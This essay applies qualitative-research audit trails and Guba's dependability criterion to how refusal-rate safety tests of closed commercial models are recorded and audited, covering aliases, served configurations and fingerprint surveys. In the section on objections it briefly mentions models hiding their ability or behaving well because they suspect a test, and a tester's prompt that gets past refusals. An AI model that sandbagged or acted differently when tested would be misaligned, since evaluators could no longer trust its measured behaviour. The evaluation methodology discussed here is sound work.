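# Qualitative audit trails as a model for reporting AI safety evaluations run on closed commercial models

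## What dependability means in qualitative research, and how closed models are tested

In qualitative research, an audit trail is a dated record of data, procedures, analyses and decisions that lets an outsider follow how a study reached its findings. Researchers who work from interviews and field notes adopted the practice around 1980, partly because they cannot repeat a study under the same conditions. By the second attempt, the interviewer has learned something and the people interviewed have changed. Outside testers of commercial AI models have a related difficulty. Most of the leading commercial models are closed, which means the developer keeps the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) and outsiders can use the model only through a provider's service. The provider can change that service without telling them.

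Suppose a research group sends 500 harmful requests to a hosted model and reports that the model refused 470 of them, or 94%. Three months later, a reader sends the same 500 requests to a model of the same name and counts 445 refusals, or 89%. The provider may have started serving a newer model under the same name, or changed a filter in front of the model. The reader may have used a different program to identify refusals. Some of the gap may be chance, since a language model normally draws its answers at random and can refuse a request one day and answer it fully the next. The first group may also have made a mistake. The developer's model report, often called a system card or model card, describes the model and its test results, and may well give a third figure from a test with another setup.

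Rerunning a test means carrying out the same procedure again, while reproducing a result means obtaining it again within a stated margin. The reader has rerun the test, as far as the published description allowed, but has not reproduced the result. The reader still can't tell whether the first group did its work properly. Qualitative researchers have argued over a very similar question for more than forty years.

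### Coding and the four criteria

Qualitative data are mostly text, which researchers analyse by coding, or assigning passages to categories. If a patient tells an interviewer about hiding an insulin pen at family dinners, one researcher might code the passage as "concealment" and another as "managing other people's worry", and the findings will differ somewhat depending on which code is used. Korstjens and Moser (2017), in *Series*, a set of guides for newcomers to qualitative work in primary care, describe a study of diabetes self-management in which two researchers analysed the first six interviews separately. The researchers then discussed each difference in their interpretations until they found the reading that best fitted the data, and they kept relabelling codes as the study proceeded. Someone who labels a chatbot's answers "refused" or "complied" is also coding, with fewer categories.

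The usual standards for judging a study fit qualitative research badly. In *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries*, Guba (1981) took four questions that researchers have to answer about any inquiry and proposed a new criterion for each.

| The question | Conventional criterion | Guba's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Truth value: how much confidence do the findings deserve for these people in this setting? | Internal validity | Credibility |
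| Applicability: how far do they hold for other people and settings? | External validity, generalizability | Transferability |
| Consistency: would they recur if someone repeated the inquiry with the same or similar people? | Reliability | Dependability |
| Neutrality: do they come from the people and conditions, and not from the inquirer's biases? | Objectivity | Confirmability |

Credibility concerns whether the people described in the findings consider them accurate, and Guba's most important test is to check the data and interpretations with those people. For transferability, the researcher describes the setting in enough detail for readers to judge whether the findings would apply in their own. Korstjens and Moser leave that judgement to readers because the researcher does not know their settings. Confirmability applies the demand for neutrality to the data rather than the researcher.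 The interviewer may have opinions, as long as an outsider can trace each finding back to the data.

Guba's criteria can be applied to a safety test even though the test produces percentages. He wrote for inquiries that assume many realities, one for each person, and thought it inappropriate under any circumstances to judge such inquiries by the conventional criteria. But he also held that the choice between the traditions depends on whose assumptions fit the thing under study, not on whether the study uses numbers. A conventional reliability check assumes that the thing being measured stays the same between measurements, and a closed model may not. An evaluator can therefore borrow the dependability criterion without accepting that there are many realities.

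### Dependability as trackable variance

Conventional researchers care about consistency because an unstable instrument limits what any result can show. Guba cites a standard theorem of test theory that validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.64 can therefore correlate at most 0.80 with what it is meant to measure. A researcher who believes in one stable reality can treat every shift in the instrument as error.

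Guba could not do that, because in an interview study the instrument is a person. Interviewers get tired and make slips, which is error in the ordinary sense. They also get better at the job, so that a question may draw out in the sixth month what it missed in the first. Meanwhile the people or the place may really have changed. Guba therefore redefined consistency as "trackable variance", meaning variation that the researcher can ascribe to sources: "so much for error, so much for reality shifts", so much for a more skilled instrument. The findings of a dependable study may move, provided that someone can account for the movement. As bookkeeping it looks like this:

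observed difference = error + change in the object of study + change in the instrument

The formula is an interpretation of Guba, whose list of sources ends with "and so on" and who gives no method for calculating the shares. In practice, qualitative researchers mostly record what they changed and why. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a recent interview study, supports its claim to dependability with a record of changes to the interview guide, sampling, codes and themes.

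With a safety test, one can sometimes go further and estimate how much each cause contributed to a difference in results. In the earlier example, the two results were 94% and 89%, a gap of five points. If the first group kept its 500 answers, the reader can run her own grader (the person, program or language model that labels each answer, for example as safe or unsafe) on them. If her grader finds 460 refusals where the first group's found 470, two of the five points come from the difference between graders. If two runs of the whole test on one afternoon also differ by a point, chance might explain one of the remaining three. The rest probably reflects a change in the model or in something around it.

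All of this depends on the stored answers, because nobody can collect a model's answers again once the model is gone. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a self-audit, ten of the fifteen named hosted models had disappeared by mid-August, about two months after the measurements. The paper recommends treating the raw outputs of each run as the primary product of an evaluation.

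The comparison with interview studies is imperfect because the untracked change occurs in a different place. An ethnographer's judgement drifts, but she can notice and record it, and she can usually see when the school she is studying gets a new head teacher. Someone testing a closed model can keep her requests and scoring rules the same, but she can't stop the model from changing and may not notice when it does. The provider holds the records she would need to work out how much of a difference in results came from the model.

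### What an auditor inspects

Guba took the audit from accountancy. He wrote that a financial auditor must check that a company keeps its books by a method the profession accepts, and must also check the bottom line by confirming that a document supports every entry and that the addition is correct. In research, the check on method became the dependability audit and the check on the bottom line became the confirmability audit. The same outsider can do both from one audit trail, which consists of documents, such as interview notes, and a running account of the process, such as a daily journal.

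In the diabetes study that Korstjens and Moser describe, the auditor was a university-based expert in the study's method from outside the research team. The auditor read the records and meeting minutes, assessed whether the team had used the method's techniques properly, and checked whether the codes followed from the raw data.

What should such a trail contain? Halpern proposed six classes of record in 1983, and Lincoln and Guba adopted them in their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry*. UConn's *Trustworthiness*, a teaching page by Del Siegle of the University of Connecticut, lists them with examples:

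- raw data: video recordings, written field notes, documents, survey results
- data reduction and analysis products: write-ups of field notes, summaries, working hypotheses, hunches
- data reconstruction and synthesis products: themes, findings, the final report
- process notes: notes on method, on trustworthiness and on the audit trail itself
- material relating to intentions and dispositions: the research proposal, personal notes, expectations
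- instrument development information: pilots, preliminary schedules, observation formats, surveys

An auditor who doubts a theme in the final report can trace it back to the summaries and then to the transcripts. If a category changed its meaning halfway through, the process notes should include the date and the reason. The audit trail also has a class of records for intentions, which have no obvious place in a laboratory notebook. These records are kept because researchers' hopes affect what they find, and an outsider who knows what the team expected can look harder at the findings that match.

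To assess dependability, an auditor tests whether the research process was reasonable, not whether anyone can replicate the result, as Lincoln and Guba made explicit in a 1982 paper on auditing. Many people nevertheless take dependability to mean that a second study would find the same thing. The UConn page defines it as whether the findings would recur if someone replicated the inquiry with similar people in a similar context. Korstjens and Moser include "the stability of findings over time" in their box of definitions, though in their main text the check is whether the analysis meets accepted standards for its design. The confusion is understandable, since Guba first posed the question of consistency in terms of replication and then answered it differently.

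The case-study methodologist Robert Yin set a stricter test. Miller (1997), writing about audits of dissertations, quotes him as saying that an auditor should be able to repeat the procedures and arrive at the same results.

A careful test of a closed model stops meeting Yin's standard on the day the provider retires the model, because nobody can repeat it, but it can remain dependable by Lincoln and Guba's standard for as long as its records can be inspected. This is an advantage, but inspection is also the easier standard to meet. A team that followed a sensible plan and kept a complete and honest record could pass inspection even if its grader mislabelled a fifth of the answers.

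Where a step can be repeated, there is also no reason only to inspect it. Once the model's answers are saved, anyone who has them and the analysis code can recompute the score. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of whether models that refuse requests in English also refuse them in Somali, reports that rerunning its analysis reproduced the result tables byte for byte, and it claims this reproducibility only for the analysis. It might therefore be sensible to apply Yin's standard to everything after the answers arrive and Lincoln and Guba's to what happened before.

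Guba wrote that taking the steps he lists raises the probability that a study is trustworthy but cannot compel anyone to accept it. He also separated criteria, such as the requirement for a dependability audit, from decision rules, which determine whether an audit is adequate. He expected that only experience would establish those rules.

### One refusal test, from prompt to score

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study was about a persuasion technique, but its measuring procedure would work for almost any refusal test. To measure baseline refusals, Jordan pooled 7,664 prompts (601 of them harmful) from ten public collections and sent each prompt once to six of the models, producing 45,984 conversations. Each conversation passed through roughly the following steps,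 although a given service may lack some of the checks.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The evaluator chooses the prompts and writes any system prompt | Evaluator |
| Call | A program sends each prompt with a model name and settings | Evaluator, apart from settings that the provider fixes or that stay at its defaults |
| Routing | The service matches the name to a version of the model | Provider |
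| Input checks | The service may add hidden instructions, and a classifier may block the request | Provider |
| Answer | The model generates text | Provider |
| Output checks | A filter may stop or replace the text | Provider |
| Storage | The evaluator saves and dates whatever comes back | Evaluator |
| Grading | A grader labels the answer | Evaluator, unless the grader is itself a hosted model |
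| Score | The evaluator turns the labels into a rate | Evaluator |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. The evaluator can write one, and the provider can add another that the evaluator never sees. Jordan used the same system prompt for every item in the main experiment. Tests of what a model can do also depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and repeated attempts that evaluators use to bring out an ability. Plain tests of whether a model will refuse a request need little elicitation.

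The call goes through an API, the interface through which a program sends prompts to a hosted model and receives its answers. The program sends sampling settings with the prompt, which control how the service generates answers. They include the temperature (how far the model may stray from the most likely next words), a length limit and the number of answers per prompt. Jordan left sampling at each provider's default because ordinary users meet the model that way. This is a good reason, but it means the provider controls these settings too and can change a default later.

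The model name matters because some names are aliases, which the provider may point at newer versions. A dated snapshot is a name that the provider offers as one fixed version. Anthropic's *Models overview*, as it stood in 2025, described aliases that moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI updated the snapshot behind the name chat-latest.

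Jordan counts eight of the nine model names as unpinned and concludes that a rerun would measure whatever the providers are serving that day. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes every Claude model ID as a pinned version, including the undated IDs introduced with the 4.6 generation, and several of Jordan's models are newer than that. If Jordan used those IDs, some of the names may be more stable than the paper assumes, though outsiders have to take the provider's word for this.

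The evaluator is testing the served configuration, which is everything on the provider's side that shapes an answer: weights, hidden instructions, filters, default settings, software and hardware. Even a pinned name covers only part of this, because Anthropic's guarantee concerns the underlying model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that a provider may update the other components, with effects on behaviour that users cannot foresee.

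The configuration can completely change a model's response. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how AI systems rate pseudo-scientific claims, one model refused to score a statement in all fifteen runs through its web interface. The same model version scored the statement 25 every time through the API.

A refusal can therefore come from a classifier that blocks the request before the model receives it, from the model itself, or from a filter that stops the answer before it reaches the user. Jordan logged classifier blocks separately because nothing a user says later in the conversation can change them. If the service does not signal a block, the evaluator has to infer the source of the refusal from the text alone. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, found refusal rates below half a per cent but still cautions that differences between models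 may reflect providers' policies as well as the models' behaviour.

Once the answer is saved, the evaluator regains some control. In Jordan's study, two judge models labelled every answer, neither from the same family as the model under test. Each judge received only the request and the response, without the model's name, and chose among "complied", "partial", "refused" and "clarify". One author also labelled 100 responses blind and agreed with the judges on 91.0% of those where the two judges agreed with each other. This is reassuring for clear cases, but it leaves out the responses on which the judges disagreed, which are presumably the hard ones. The judges are also language models, so a judge that runs on a provider's service can change between runs, just as the tested model can. Evaluators can track such changes more easily when they run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.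 *SomaliBench Eval* even lists the version numbers of the software that served its models.

A later auditor benefits from a file with a row for each answer. The review file of *SomaliBench Eval* has columns for the prompt, the response, the model's identifier, the judge's label and stated reason, a human label and notes. Jordan promises to release the items, the label for each trial and the analysis code, but withholds the models' raw answers to the harmful prompts. For those prompts, outsiders will be able to check the arithmetic but not the labels.

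The refusal rate also depends on how answers are counted. In the screening run, Jordan counted a prompt as refused when both judges labeled it that way. In the main experiment, an answer counted as complied only when both judges labeled it that way, and all others, including those the judges disagreed on, counted as not complied. The rules treat partial and disputed answers differently, so readers need to know which one produced a reported rate. Suppose both judges label 450 of 500 answers "refused" and 20 "complied", and the other 30 are partial or disputed. The refusal rate is 90% under the screening rule, but 96% if every answer that didn't count as complied is called a refusal.

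The last step is to attach a margin. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses 141 prompts about biological research, reports each model's refusal rate with a 95% Wilson interval. For *x* refusals in *n* answers, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 470 refusals in 500 answers, this formula gives 91.6% to 95.8%, and for 445 it gives 86.0% to 91.5%. The two intervals narrowly avoid overlapping, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but ten answers to the same request are not. Jordan therefore computed margins by resampling whole requests 10,000 times, and found that precision depended on the number of different requests and not on how often each one was sent. Neither method accounts for a provider changing its filter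 between the two runs.

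## Eleven audits of dissertations, 1994 to 1996

Guba left people to learn from experience when an audit is good enough. Dana Miller gained some of that experience by auditing eleven doctoral dissertations between 1994 and 1996. Miller's 1997 account of the work describes what happens when an outsider goes through a researcher's files, including how long the audit takes and which faults the researcher can still repair at that stage.

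### The auditor's steps and the decision log

Lincoln and Guba set out eight steps for an auditor in their 1982 paper. The outcome depends mostly on steps 3, 6 and 7. In step 3 the auditor checks whether the audit trail is complete, and stops if it isn't. In step 6 the auditor judges whether the researcher had good reasons for any changes in method, and in step 7 the auditor judges whether the conclusions follow from the data.

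An auditor who continued past step 3 despite gaps in the records would have to ask the researcher to fill them from memory, and would then be auditing the researcher's recollections. Stopping there may seem harsh, since a study with incomplete records could still be good.

The rule is awkward for tests of closed models because the provider holds part of the record. Read strictly, step 3 would end nearly every audit of such a test. A more workable approach might be for the auditor and the evaluator to agree beforehand which claims the audit covers, and for the auditor to demand complete records for those. For example, the auditor could check the claim "Our grader labelled 470 of these 500 answers as refusals" without anything from the provider, but would need the provider's records to check "The model became less cautious between March and June".

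Step 6 is possible only if the researcher kept records at the time. Lincoln and Guba therefore ask for logs that include each decision about method, with its date and reason. Suppose the group that sent 500 harmful requests to a hosted model changed its grader halfway through. An entry that reads "12 March: new grader instructions" is nearly useless to an auditor. A better entry would record that the grader had been counting any answer with a warning as a refusal, that an answer with a warning and usable instructions now counts as complied, and that the group regraded everything it had already collected.

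The longer entry lets an auditor look up some of the disputed answers and check whether the complaint about the old grader was fair. The date is also useful, because if the group had already seen its scores by 12 March, it could have picked the rule that gave the result it wanted, perhaps without meaning to.

Lincoln and Guba's 1985 book offers more detailed questions for step 7, and *Expert qualitative researchers and the use of audit trails* (Cutcliffe and McKenna, 2004) quotes the main ones. The auditor checks whether the findings are grounded in the data, then judges whether the inferences are logical, including the category labels and the quality of the interpretations, and assesses how much the inquirer's bias has influenced the work. In a refusal test, grounding is quick to check because anyone can pick an answer labelled "refused" and read it. The other questions call for judgement,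 and two competent auditors could answer them differently.

The procedure in that book came from Halpern's 1983 dissertation. Halpern thought it would work for all forms of inquiry, but Lincoln and Guba warned that some of the six classes of record may not suit a given qualitative study.

### What Miller checked and found

Miller's own procedure had fifteen steps and took 13 to 18 hours per dissertation, or roughly two working days. The eleven audits together come to between 143 and 198 hours. An audit is short compared with the years a doctorate takes, but it is a lot to ask of a colleague as a favour.

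Some of the audit time went to comparing interview tapes with their transcripts. Every later stage of the analysis relies on the transcripts, so a transcription error is hard to catch afterward. If a typist leaves out a "not", the researcher may correctly code the sentence as typed, build a theme on it and quote it in the final chapter. An auditor who reads only the written records will find nothing wrong with any of these steps.

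An auditor with two days can't listen to everything, though. Twenty interviews of an hour each would already take longer than the whole audit. Suppose the auditor checks five of the twenty transcripts, chosen at random, and two of the twenty contain serious errors. The chance that the auditor misses both is

(15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.55

The auditor would probably report that the transcripts were fine. Saved answers from a language model are much quicker to check. If a grader has mislabelled 25 of 500 answers and an auditor reads 50 at random, the auditor has only about a 7% chance of drawing none of the mislabelled ones. Estimating how many there are is harder than finding one, and the auditor still has to recognise a wrong label, but a safety test is clearly easier to audit in this respect than a set of interviews.

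Miller found faults, and the students repaired some of them but left others. Whether a student can repair a fault depends partly on what material survives. A student who kept the tapes can correct a transcript and recode the passage, but nobody can go back and ask a question that should have come up in an interview a year ago.

In one case, the researcher abandoned the interview protocol, the set of questions prepared for each interview. This may well have been the right decision, since continuing to ask questions that don't work harms the study. If the researcher records the change in a dated entry with a reason, an auditor can judge whether it made sense.

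The auditor can't undo the change, however. If the student had already interviewed some people with the original protocol, they answered different questions from the people interviewed later. Any difference between the two groups could come from the people or from the questions. In terms of Guba's trackable variance, the log shows a source of variation but not its size. The student can do little more than disclose the problem in the dissertation and claim less.

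Safety tests have both kinds of change. Suppose an evaluator sends the first 250 requests with a system prompt that describes the model as a customer-service assistant, decides that the prompt makes the model unusually cautious, and sends the other 250 without it. The evaluator can resend the first 250 without the prompt if the provider still serves the same model. Otherwise, the evaluator can only report the two halves separately. Changing the grader is much less serious, because the evaluator can regrade the saved answers. Decisions about collecting answers therefore most need careful log entries, and the evaluator has to make them first, with the least information.

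Miller's account may be biased in the audits' favor. Miller carried out the audits, wrote the report on them, and had taught seven of the eleven students. Miller also interviewed eight of the students and three faculty members. The students had reason to be polite about the audits, since the interviewer had audited their dissertations and, in some cases, taught them. The three students whom Miller did not interview may have thought less of the audits. Because Miller did all eleven, there is also no way to tell how much the results depended on the auditor. A second auditor might have passed over some of these faults and found others.

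The account is good evidence that such an audit is possible and of the resources it requires. It is also fair evidence that audits uncover real faults, since a tape either matches its transcript or doesn't. It is weaker evidence that audits improve research.

### Who can act as auditor

Miller's position raises the question of how independent an auditor has to be. The auditor in the diabetes study that Korstjens and Moser describe came from outside the research team, which seems like a minimum. Lincoln and Guba went further in 1985, in a passage that Cutcliffe and McKenna quote. They suggested that it may be useful to wait until a study is almost finished before bringing in the auditor, because an auditor who joins earlier might be "coopted". An auditor who has attended the team's meetings for a year has probably come to share its assumptions, and may have suggested some of them.

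Another approach is to accept that auditors often know the people they audit, and to have the relationship disclosed. *Reflections and review on the audit procedure* (2018), which draws on its authors' experience and a review of studies that used one particular audit procedure, recommends that researchers report their relationship with the auditor and the function of the audit, and have the audit trail documents available for review. Miller's account does well on the first point, since readers know about the seven former students only because Miller reported them.

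For a test of a commercial model, the auditor's relationship with the developer would include money and access, so readers would want to know who paid the auditor, whether the auditor also works for the developer, and whether the developer could block publication. None of these ties necessarily makes an audit worthless, because an auditor close to the developer may be the only outsider who can see its records. Some proposals for confidential review of AI evaluations accept close ties in exchange for that access.

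A special auditor may not be necessary. In a commentary printed with Cutcliffe and McKenna's article, the nursing researcher Tina Koch argues that readers are the ultimate auditors. On this view, researchers should keep a journal of their decisions, ideas and discomforts and work it into the published text, so that readers can see how an interpretation came about even if they would have reached a different one.

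This works only if readers get the trail. Miller reports that attaching audits to journal submissions never became common, so readers who wanted an outside check usually would have had none. Safety testers also have good reasons to withhold some of the trail, as Jordan does with the models' raw answers to harmful prompts. An appointed auditor could read those answers without anyone publishing them.

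### Objections from within qualitative research

Morse, Barrett and colleagues (2002), who wanted qualitative studies to be more rigorous, made the best-known criticism of this approach. *Verification Strategies for Establishing Reliability and Validity in Qualitative Research* argues that the field had moved responsibility for quality from the investigator to outside reviewers. Under the older view, researchers caught their mistakes while they worked. After the 1980s, many came to rely on procedures that establish trustworthiness at the end, when it may be too late to correct a serious problem.

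They write that an audit trail can prove which decisions a researcher made, but that such trails "do little to identify the quality of those decisions" or the rationale behind them. They also consider a trail of little use for identifying the shortcomings that damaged a study.

Parts of this criticism go too far. The kind of log Lincoln and Guba asked for does contain the rationale, because the researcher has to enter a reason with each decision. Miller's audits also found shortcomings. The point about quality is harder to answer. A researcher can give a clear, dated and sincere reason for a bad decision, and the auditor may not know enough to object. An evaluator might write "used the standard set of 500 requests, for comparability with earlier work" without realising that the model's developer had trained it on those requests. Only an auditor who knew about the training data, or thought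 to ask, would see the problem.

Morse and colleagues would rather have researchers check their work as they go. Among other things, they want the question, method and data to fit together, the sample to suit the topic, and analysis to start while data are still coming in. Early analysis is also useful in safety tests. Researchers who read the first fifty answers before sending the other 450 requests may notice that the length limit is cutting answers off and that the grader is scoring the fragments as refusals. If they don't read the answers until three months later, the model may no longer be available for a rerun.

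According to the same article, people who evaluate finished research often forget that the researcher may have had to decide quickly, without knowing how the study would turn out. An auditor can correct for this only by knowing what the researcher knew at the time, and the obvious place to find that is a log written that day. The article doesn't make this argument for dated logs itself.

They argue from experience and principle rather than by comparing audited studies with unaudited ones, so the claim that audit trails have little to do with actual reliability and validity is as untested as the opposite claim.

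Cutcliffe and McKenna object on different grounds. Drawing on work about expert nurses, they argue that expert researchers no longer follow explicit rules and often can't explain how they reached a finding, and are likely to say only that it felt right. Reviewers who judge findings by the record of how the researcher reached them may therefore give the most experienced researchers the lowest ratings. Cutcliffe and McKenna propose judging a theory more by its usefulness, meaning whether it explains, predicts and solves problems for the people it concerns.

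They add that logic differs between people. Two mental health nurses can start from the same evidence that close observation often fails to protect suicidal patients. One concludes that nurses need better training in observation, and the other that patients need a different form of care. Both arguments are coherent, so an auditor who disagrees with the researcher's conclusion hasn't shown that the researcher reasoned badly. An auditor who arrives late and stays detached is also unlikely to read the data as the researcher did after months with the participants.

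This is a good argument against expecting an auditor to reach the same findings, which is close to what Yin wanted. It is a weaker argument against the dependability audit, which allows that a reasonable person could have proceeded differently.

They also argue that findings are easy to trace back to the data when the researcher stays close to the participants' own words, and much harder to trace when the researcher interprets those words. A refusal rate is fairly easy to trace, since a label such as "refused" adds little to the model's answer. A claim that a model hid its ability, or that it behaved well because it suspected a test, is much harder to trace because it requires more interpretation. Two people can read the same transcript and disagree about such a claim. An audit trail will help them see where they disagree, but it won't settle who is right.

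Some experienced safety testers rely on intuition they can't explain. A tester may find a prompt that gets past a model's refusals and be unable to say how she thought of it. This hardly matters, because the saved conversation shows that the prompt worked. But if she reports that she tried for two weeks and found nothing serious, readers need to know what she tried, and her intuition that the model is safe can't replace that record. Usefulness is also a poor test of such a finding, since people may discover that it was wrong only when someone gets dangerous help from the model.

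Koch accepts part of the case for experts. She thinks experienced researchers can do without the rules, while novices need them. But she thinks Cutcliffe and McKenna attack a narrow version of the audit trail, built on Halpern's rules, and ignore later work that used it more freely.

More recently, Timonen, Foley and Conlon (2024), in *Quality in qualitative research*, warn that heavy reliance on checklists can let poor work pass as good. They point out that a team can correctly report that its interviews lasted between 30 and 75 minutes and still have poor data because nobody engaged properly with the people interviewed. Similarly, a safety evaluator could accurately report drawing ten answers per request at a temperature of 1, but have used requests that no real attacker would send. Timonen and colleagues accept that checklists can help to gauge some recognised signs of rigour.

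### Auditing during the study

One response to the complaint about lateness is to start the audit earlier. Akkerman, Admiraal and colleagues (2008), in *Auditing quality of research in social sciences*, redesigned Halpern's procedure, with guidelines for both the researcher and the auditor. *Audit summary* describes an audit that followed their version. The researcher first gave the auditor material to read and explained the purpose of the study and of the audit. They then agreed that the audit would cover the introduction and the methods, and they agreed on three criteria: whether the auditor could see what the researcher had done, understand it and find it acceptable. They also held discussions along the way to improve the study while it could still change.

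This addresses much of what worried Morse and colleagues, but it brings back the danger that made Lincoln and Guba want to wait. An auditor whose suggestions have shaped the methods is partly judging her own advice when she finds them acceptable. A report should therefore specify whether the auditor helped improve the design or checked the finished study. Both are worth knowing, but readers should not mistake one for the other. For an important test, it might be sensible to use two people, one to criticise the plan before the first request is sent and another to inspect the records afterwards.

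An audit held only at the end of a project can also affect the work that comes before it. Miller found that the students kept their records differently because they expected an auditor to read them. *The Research Audit Trail* (2020), a set of guidelines for qualitative researchers, similarly argues for keeping a trail throughout a project because it encourages researchers to reflect critically at every stage.

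The finding has the same weaknesses as the rest of Miller's account, and better records don't necessarily mean better decisions. Still, the effect is easy to believe, since someone who has to write down a reason for dropping a protocol may at least check whether they have one. It also somewhat weakens the objection that audits come too late, because the students changed what they did long before Miller looked at their files.

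To get this effect, an evaluator has to arrange the audit before the test begins. A researcher who starts an audit late in an interview study loses some detail, but may be able to telephone a participant and ask again. If an evaluator thinks of an audit only after testing a closed model, they may find that nobody saved the sampling settings and that the provider has withdrawn the model.

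## Does a dated model name identify a fixed model?

A dated snapshot name may not refer to the same thing a year later, although an evaluator preparing for an audit will probably choose one over an alias for that purpose. A provider can keep a snapshot's weights and still change other parts of the served configuration.

Some evidence comes from system_fingerprint, a short string that OpenAI attaches to answers from one of its APIs. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the string represents the backend configuration that the model runs with. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected these strings for two months. If a dated name always led to the same configuration, they should have found only one string for it.

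### The fingerprint survey

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent 69,600 requests to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 to each, in batches of 100. Each name received about two batches a day. Every request came from one account in the United States and used the same prompt, length limit, temperature (zero) and seed (a number meant to make the random draws repeatable). Only the time varied on their side, so any variation in the strings had to come from OpenAI's side.

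| Model name | Type | Distinct fingerprints | Share of requests with the commonest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Even the most stable model name, the May 2024 snapshot, returned 37 different fingerprints. The chance that two of its answers, picked at random, have the same fingerprint can't exceed the share of the most common fingerprint, so it is at most 18.8%. For gpt-4.1, it is at most 7.2%. An evaluator who repeats a test weeks later and sees a different fingerprint therefore learns very little, because that was the most likely outcome anyway.

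The strings show which aliases go with which snapshots. The alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 strings, or 88.3% of the alias's strings and 94.0% of the snapshot's. This is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which said the alias pointed to that snapshot. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 strings with its own snapshot, or 70.0% of the alias's strings and 95.7% of the snapshot's. The other two snapshots shared no strings with any other name.

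For gpt-4.1, the alias returned 67 strings that never appeared for the snapshot, while the snapshot returned only seven that never appeared for the alias. If both names led to the same pool of servers, equal numbers of requests should produce roughly equal numbers of unshared strings. OpenAI may have served the alias from more configurations than the snapshot, or the batches for the two names may have been sent at different times.

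### What a new fingerprint means

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field can't serve as a stable reference, and their numbers clearly support this. They also write that the figures undermine the assumption that dated names lead to a consistent serving configuration, which is probably right if OpenAI describes the field accurately. But the survey counted labels without comparing the answers that came with them, so it doesn't show that the weights changed or that the model began to answer differently.

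OpenAI has never published what goes into the fingerprint string. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, returns a field of the same name. According to vLLM's documentation, its string by default contains the software version, the way the operator has split the model across processors, and a short code that depends on the model's identity and several technical settings. An operator who upgrades the software or spreads the same weights over more processors will get a new fingerprint.

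OpenAI's field may work differently, but the survey's results look like those of a label that depends on both the weights and how they are served. Snapshots with different weights would never share a string, and a single set of weights would have a different string for each way of serving it. The alternative is that OpenAI served 37 different sets of weights in two months under the name of a model from May 2024, and there is no obvious reason it would do that.

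A new fingerprint shows that the label has changed, and perhaps the infrastructure too. The same weights can give somewhat different answers on different hardware, but the fingerprint doesn't show how large the difference is.

OpenAI also now marks both the fingerprint and the seed as deprecated, and Ristea and Mavroudis found no fingerprint in the newer Responses API. Where the fingerprint still exists, evaluators should probably save it, because doing so takes little effort. If they recorded only "gpt-4o" as the model name, they could compare the saved fingerprints with the strings for each snapshot to work out which snapshot they had reached.

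### Bound and unbound claims

In ordinary software security, a claim comes with an identifier that fixes what the claim is about. An audit of a device's built-in software cites a hash, a short code computed from the file, and anyone can check whether their own file has the same hash. Ristea and Mavroudis want something similar for AI evaluations. In their definition, *r* is the mechanism that leads from a name *i* to a configuration, such as the provider's routing. *C* is the context in which people will use the claim, which may be a stretch of time, a region, a group of users or a combination of these. The name is stable over the context if there is one configuration *s* for which

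*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every observation *c* in *C*

A claim about the model is bound if the name is stable in this sense and leads to a configuration, and unbound otherwise.

When the research group reported that the model refused 94% of 500 harmful requests, it also implied that readers who use the same model name will reach the configuration it tested. If the claim is not tied to a specific configuration, the 94% may still be correct, but readers cannot reach the system that produced it.

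The name of a dated snapshot is like a tag in Git, the tool that most programmers use to keep versions of their code. A tag, such as the name of a release, normally stays on one version, but someone can move it. An alias is like a Git branch, which moves by design. Git also computes a hash from the content of each commit, so the hash can never come to refer to anything else, but outsiders have no such identifier for a closed model.

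Taken strictly, the definition would leave almost every claim about a hosted model unbound, because some part of the served configuration is always changing. Ristea and Mavroudis avoid this by counting a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, but it is hard to decide which differences are material. For a refusal test, a new filter clearly is material and a new data centre probably isn't, but the fingerprint looks the same in both cases. An evaluator might do better to define "material" in advance for one claim, for example as any change that moves the refusal rate by more than two points. Someone would then have to measure the rate again to tell whether a change was material.

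A claim such as "On 12 March, 470 of the 500 answers we received under this name were refusals" can be true even if the name doesn't identify a fixed model, because it describes only what happened on one day. But the result may not hold for another month, user or provider if the name doesn't always refer to the same model.

An auditor may test a model before release and certify it, and regulators routinely take the certificate to cover whatever version the public uses. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. An auditor who had tested Grok that autumn could not have known whether the results applied to either version.

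People also apply claims about a closed model from one provider to another. For instance, a customer using an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud service Azure may rely on a test that someone ran on OpenAI's own API. The two services can use the same model name with different filters, so the name alone doesn't show that the result holds on Azure.

### When behaviour did change

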